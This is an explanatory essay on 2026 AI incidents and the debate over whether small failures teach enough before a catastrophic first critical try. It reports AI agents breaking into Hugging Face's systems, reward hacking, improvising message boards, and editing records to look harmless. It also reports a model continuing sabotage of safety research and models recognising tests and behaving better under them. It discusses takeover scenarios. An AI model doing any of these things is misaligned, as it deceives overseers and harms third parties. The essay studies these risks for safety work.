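Evaluators who are already inside a company can notice a problem before it becomes public, and they do not have to negotiate access during a crisis. If METR staff had been reading OpenAI's internal reports in late May, they might have recognised the importance of the message board, or they might have missed it, as OpenAI's own leaders did. The NRC's permanent inspectors have a similar role at nuclear plants, but they work for an agency that can fine the operator.

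There are also very few such evaluators. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has staff inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and AISI chose it to review AISI's incident. Working with several companies helps METR's staff see common patterns, but a blind spot at this one small organisation could affect the scrutiny of much of the industry.

### Sharing between companies and the effect of lawsuits

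Companies already share some incidents through third parties. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a May 2026 report that documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Those exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many fixes they have led to.

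Pooling incident reports matters because one company's cases can lead people to underestimate what a model might do. Anthropic wrote in September that Claude had not tried to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents the company had found. But in AISI's test, an agent based on Mythos 5, one of the models in those incidents, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The system for reporting security flaws in ordinary software is more established. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited to the software's maker, which could then fix them for other customers too. Lessons about a model's behaviour do not spread as easily. OpenAI published its first notice on 21 July, and AISI's agents began to misbehave on 25 July, in a test with open internet access and no live monitoring. The two set-ups were different, and four days left very little time to reconsider the test. But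 AISI conceded that it had not revisited its policy on internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

Lawsuits could make companies less open. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI had written that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Investigators need admissions like this, but a plaintiff's lawyer can quote them. American law keeps NTSB reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, partly to avoid this conflict, but no equivalent rule protects a voluntary report on an AI incident.

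The threat of a lawsuit can also encourage safety, since a company that expects to pay for harm has more reason to prevent it. The companies kept disclosing under legal pressure. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors in the same month that California sued. It is too early to know whether their next reports will be as frank. A protection modelled on aviation's could shield honest reports without shielding the negligence they describe, because plaintiffs could still prove their case from other evidence.

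### How long a lesson stays valid

Airbus's four generations of jets entered service 8 to 16 years apart, which left plenty of time to learn from each before the next. By contrast, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, less than four months after AISI's incident with Mythos 5 in late July. In October, less than three weeks before that release, AISI published its analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

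Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically if any assumption stops being true. The categories for recording incidents can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification based on the AI methods of a decade ago, which would now put most incidents under "other".

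Some lessons from incidents still apply to later models. OpenAI traces part of the Hugging Face attack to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. About ten years ago, a program playing a boat-racing game did this by circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. Developers have known about the problem since at least then but have not solved it. Rules about isolating tests, passing on warnings and giving somebody the authority to stop a run should also remain useful, whichever model a company is testing.

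It is harder to tell whether a particular model's faults are gone. In AISI's replays of the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They also stated more often that they were in a test, so AISI cannot be sure how much of the improvement would remain if they believed the situation was real.

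## Whether lessons from smaller AI failures carry over to a catastrophe

No AI failure has yet done harm that humanity could not recover from, so accident records cannot show whether smaller failures, such as the break-ins of 2026, will teach developers enough to prevent an irreversible one. People who disagree about this rely instead on arguments, comparisons with older technologies and experiments on current models.

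### Why an experience curve needs survivable failures

The accident rates for aviation, mining and nuclear power all come from industries that survived their accidents. Aviation's deadliest accident killed 583 people in 1977, when two Boeing 747s collided at Tenerife, and airlines kept flying while investigators worked. Even at Chernobyl, engineers modified the other three reactors because of the explosion and restarted them, and the last ran until 2000.

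An engineer can plot an experience curve by running a machine until it fails, repairing it and running it again. If the first failure would destroy the laboratory, the engineer has only a count of safe runs and no curve to plot. After 1,000 safe runs, the chance of failure could still be as high as one in 333 per run, by the 3/N rule that applies to reactors without core damage. That limit holds only if the next run resembles the earlier ones, which is the main point in dispute with AI.

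### What the first critical try is

The first critical try is the first time a failure of AI alignment would be impossible to correct. An AI system is aligned if its aims match what its developers intend. In the usual example, developers build one or more systems that could permanently take control from humanity, and people's safety from then on depends on those systems not trying to do so.

The "try" is the developers' attempt to build a safe system, not the system's attempt to seize power. The try may happen without anyone recognising it at the time. Succeeding once doesn't end the danger, because a more capable later system could fail in a new way.

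The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that having only one chance is not alarming in itself. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if it is poisoned, but it almost certainly isn't. Having only one chance is worrying if failure is reasonably likely and people cannot learn enough beforehand to make it unlikely.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for about two decades, thinks both are true of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He believes experiments on weaker systems teach something, but probably not enough. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he complains that critics take him to mean they teach nothing.

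His reason is that developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone. Their plan for a stronger system must therefore rely on evidence gathered under different conditions, and the stronger system may know they are different. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The same person has far more reason to steal the billion, and an AI would also be more capable by the second test.

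Yudkowsky doesn't think a repair mechanism removes the problem, because the mechanism can fail too. The Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio, and it worked on Mars for six years. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers couldn't undo the mistake.

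Nor does he think that many small, recoverable failures make the whole project recoverable. France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, using what it had learned in the First World War. Its commanders expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, and probably a week, which would leave time to move troops. In 1940 the Germans got through and France fell. France could survive losing a battle, but whatever it learned from this one came too late to save the war. (Germany also had only one chance at that invasion, and it succeeded, so having one chance does not make failure likely.)

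### How well Mars Observer fits

Yudkowsky's most detailed example is Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. In his account, propellant vapours probably leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during the long flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, test chambers on Earth and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it had not reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

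The official investigation fits his argument even better than his own summary does. Investigators concluded that NASA had relied too heavily on equipment from satellites in Earth orbit, whose engines did not have to lie idle for months before firing. The equipment's good record came from conditions that seemed similar but differed in this important respect. The explanation is only a best guess, because controllers had switched off the probe's transmitter before the tanks were pressurised, so it sent no data about the failure.

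But NASA survived the loss, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that it ended only the project. The agency put copies of most of the instruments on another probe, Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked for nine years.

Yudkowsky also chose a mission that failed, Mars Observer. It is good evidence that careful engineers can fail at something new, but it is little help in estimating how often they do. Other new missions succeeded. Viking 1 landed safely on Mars on NASA's first attempt to land there. In 2012 a rocket-powered crane lowered the Curiosity rover to the Martian surface on cables, even though engineers could not test the crane in full on Earth. The Webb telescope unfolded in space in 2022, although NASA had counted 344 possible faults, any one of which could have ended the mission.

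Yudkowsky replies that NASA understood its probes far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model. If he is right, the successes in space are weak evidence that AI developers would succeed the first time.

### Preparing for events that nobody had seen

Nuclear scientists had to predict some events without a full rehearsal, and their record is mixed. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) says the bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They thought only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would add to the explosion, but the other, lithium-7, also turned into tritium, which fuels fusion. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused deaths, though the number of deaths is still disputed.

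The United States had already exploded a large thermonuclear device in 1952, but its main fuel was liquid deuterium, so the test could not have revealed the mistake about lithium. The designers had since switched to a fuel outside their experience without realising how much the change mattered.

Physicists did better on a question where an error could have ended almost all life on Earth. In 1946 they correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They calculated that the heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, even if the reactions were more favourable to ignition than anyone expected.

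Castle Bravo's designers assumed that a poorly understood reaction would have no effect, while the physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere made worst-case assumptions about what they did not understand. Pessimistic calculations can sometimes replace trial and error, but only where the theory is good enough to identify the worst case. AI researchers have no comparable theory for working out the worst that a more capable system might do.

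Reactor designers also planned for accidents that had never happened. American regulators required plants to withstand a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, an accident no commercial reactor has had. Researchers in Idaho simulated such breaks in a reactor with about a sixtieth of a commercial plant's power.

This planning helped at Three Mile Island, where the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. But the accident began with a small leak, and the President's Commission found that the industry and regulators had concentrated too much on large breaks. Although the designers had expected a different kind of accident, the building still protected the public because its protection did not depend on how the accident started.

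### The case for learning before the critical point

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, accepts that there will be a critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that developers can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. For instance, they can build small examples of alignment failure and measure how well they understand a model's internal workings.

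He also doubts that developers will face a sudden jump from weak systems to strong ones. They can keep training and correcting a system as it gradually becomes more capable. Training rewards impressive work, so it would tend to weed out a system that hid its abilities until it could win. Developers would therefore see slightly weaker versions of a dangerous ability first. They can also study deception in advance, and use AI to speed up safety research before AI can cause a catastrophe.

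Christiano still thinks there is a good chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and that very strong systems may come soon after weak ones. His main concern about the critical try is that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it in time. Coal companies had the same institutional weakness. They knew how to prevent roof falls but did too little for decades.

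OpenAI uses a similar argument to justify releasing its systems gradually. In 2019 it held back the full version of its GPT-2 model as a precaution. By 2025 it expected a series of steadily more capable systems instead of one sudden leap. It argued that people learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

Anthropic argued in 2023 that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need such systems to study them. This is a reason to build strong systems under close supervision, but it also implies that weaker systems may not reveal every problem. Anthropic profits from the development that its argument supports.

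### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that earlier failures are informative, so their disagreement is about quantity. A simple calculation shows why the quantity matters so much. Suppose a future system could have ten independent faults, any one of which would be catastrophic, and that developers have the same chance of finding and fixing each one beforehand:

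| Chance of fixing each fault | Chance of fixing all ten |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Developers with an 80% chance of fixing each of ten faults would have learned a great deal, but they would still have only an 11% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If a separate safeguard stopped nine out of ten of the remaining faults from causing a catastrophe, the chance that each fault caused one would fall from 20% to 2%, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise to 82%.

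The safeguard helps this much only if it works independently of the faults. A capable AI might attack whatever is meant to contain it, a threat that a reactor's containment building does not face. Nobody knows the real number of faults or the chance of finding them, so the calculation cannot settle the argument. But it shows that both sides can be right about how much developers learn from weaker systems and still expect opposite outcomes.

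### Whether developers can avoid a critical try

Carlsmith agrees that developers can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI that tries to take over and fails. He also says that people got the Moon landing right the first time, though it was complicated, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real thing. Apollo 10 flew to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface two months before Apollo 11 landed.

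He thinks it may be possible to avoid some kinds of critical try altogether, by never letting AI systems reach a position from which they could take over:

| Situation to avoid | Carlsmith's view of the prospects |
|---|---|
| One AI system could take over alone | Possible to avoid, if people and their defences stay strong enough relative to every single system |
| Several systems could take over by working together | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others, though limiting communication between them could help |
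| Many systems could take over by seeking power separately within a short time | Harder still, because they need no communication and a war or disaster could tempt them all at once |
| The same, but over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people can notice and correct each case |

Limiting communication between AI agents is already difficult, as OpenAI found when its agents improvised message boards before the Hugging Face break-in. Those agents were far from able to take over the world, and more capable ones would probably be harder to stop from communicating.

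Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI is heading for such a catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations will demand reliable performance in less important work before they let AI make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it a more powerful role.

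"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could turn out to be zero. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. The paper treats deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and if those methods fail, outside defences such as good cybersecurity still help.

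Kapoor and Narayanan defended this emphasis on resilience again in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, mainly as protection against the misuse of AI. They argue that restrictions on releasing models depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, and that people can control AI adequately without aligning it.

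The incidents of 2026 support parts of both positions. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks to come mainly from deploying AI, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests. A rule that AI must be proven before deployment does not protect against what it does before then. On the other hand, ordinary defences worked. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, and in AISI's test a human reviewer rejected the malicious code. Nobody knows whether such defences would stop a much more capable system.

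### How alike weaker and stronger systems are

Lessons carry over best if a stronger system differs from a weaker one only in degree. If simple systems misbehave, an optimist can say that more capable ones will not, and if simple systems behave well, a pessimist can say that the problems have yet to appear. Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that his main worry was whether experiments could settle such disagreements before the critical stage.

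A newer AI model can improve on one safety measure and get worse on another. In April 2026 AISI reported that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models. Neither started to sabotage that research on its own. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was already under way about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, which refusal rates alone would not have shown.

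Training can also matter more than size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 openly available models could tell tests from real use. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 0.07. If dangerous tendencies follow the same pattern, a small change in training could invalidate a lesson even if the next model is no larger.

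### How fast capability grows relative to investigation

Investigators need to finish while the lesson still applies. The NTSB took about a year to explain the collision near Washington, and at least eight inquiries of that length would fit between one generation of jets and the next. The AI investigations of 2026 took only weeks or months, but Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5 so quickly that AISI barely had time for one investigation between them.

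Discovering an incident can take longer than investigating it. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January that its first scan had missed. In those seven months, the company introduced several new models, including Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

Christiano's hope that AI will speed up safety research applies here too, but METR's experience with AI analysts after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that faster work is not always more reliable. Capability is also growing quickly. Even Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, which is sceptical of many company claims, reported "mounting evidence" in May 2026 that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

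### When a system recognises a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas an aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. If the model behaves better during tests, its record of near misses will make it look safer than it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations where it has the chance, but never in a test that it recognises. If each new version recognises more tests and is otherwise no safer, the results would be:

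| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in real use | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.05% |

A plot of the last column would show a twentyfold improvement that looked just like an experience curve, even though the model's users were no safer.

Recent models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and Anthropic has since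 replaced it with more capable models.

These scores measure how well models can recognize a test, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the models act on that ability. The scores exaggerate the problem if models detect signs of a test only when asked, and understate it if models hide what they detect. The records of real use came from public sources and may differ from a company's normal traffic.

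Nayan and colleagues found that some of models' apparent ability to recognize tests is shallow. The best open model scored 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people. When the format of the prompts gave no clue to their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622 and several models did no better than guessing, apparently because they had learned to recognize only the format of test questions.

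The researchers also varied what the prompt said about the model's situation. On average, the 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. This fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, so models may look safer than they are when the prompt says they are being graded. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Most of these models were much smaller than frontier models, and the effect varied widely between them.

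A model can also behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation before the models reached real companies' systems. In such cases, test results could exaggerate the danger. Investigators therefore cannot correct for models recognizing tests by assuming that every model is somewhat more dangerous than it appears.

AISI found no spontaneous sabotage when it tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. However, it could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they detected that they were being tested. A nuclear inspector can also miss a fault in a pump, but the pump does not work differently because it is being inspected.

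Machines have deceived their testers before, but only because people programmed them to. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers found the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

AI researchers are trying a similar remedy. In November 2025 AISI described a tool that imitates a coding agent's everyday work inside an AI company. Models tested with this tool much less often considered that they might be in a test. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test, and Li and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing or strengthening those signs changed how safely the model behaved. Outsiders usually cannot do this with the most capable models, because the companies keep the internals private.

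Even a perfectly realistic test would not solve Yudkowsky's problem of the ten dollars and the billion. Developers can make a model believe that it is doing ordinary work, but they cannot safely give it a real opportunity to take over. A model waiting for such an opportunity would behave well in both tests and ordinary use. Developers might still catch a weaker model that misjudged its chances and acted too early, which would be an exceptionally valuable near miss. If they responded only by training the model until it stopped trying, they could not be sure whether it had given up the aim or learned to wait.
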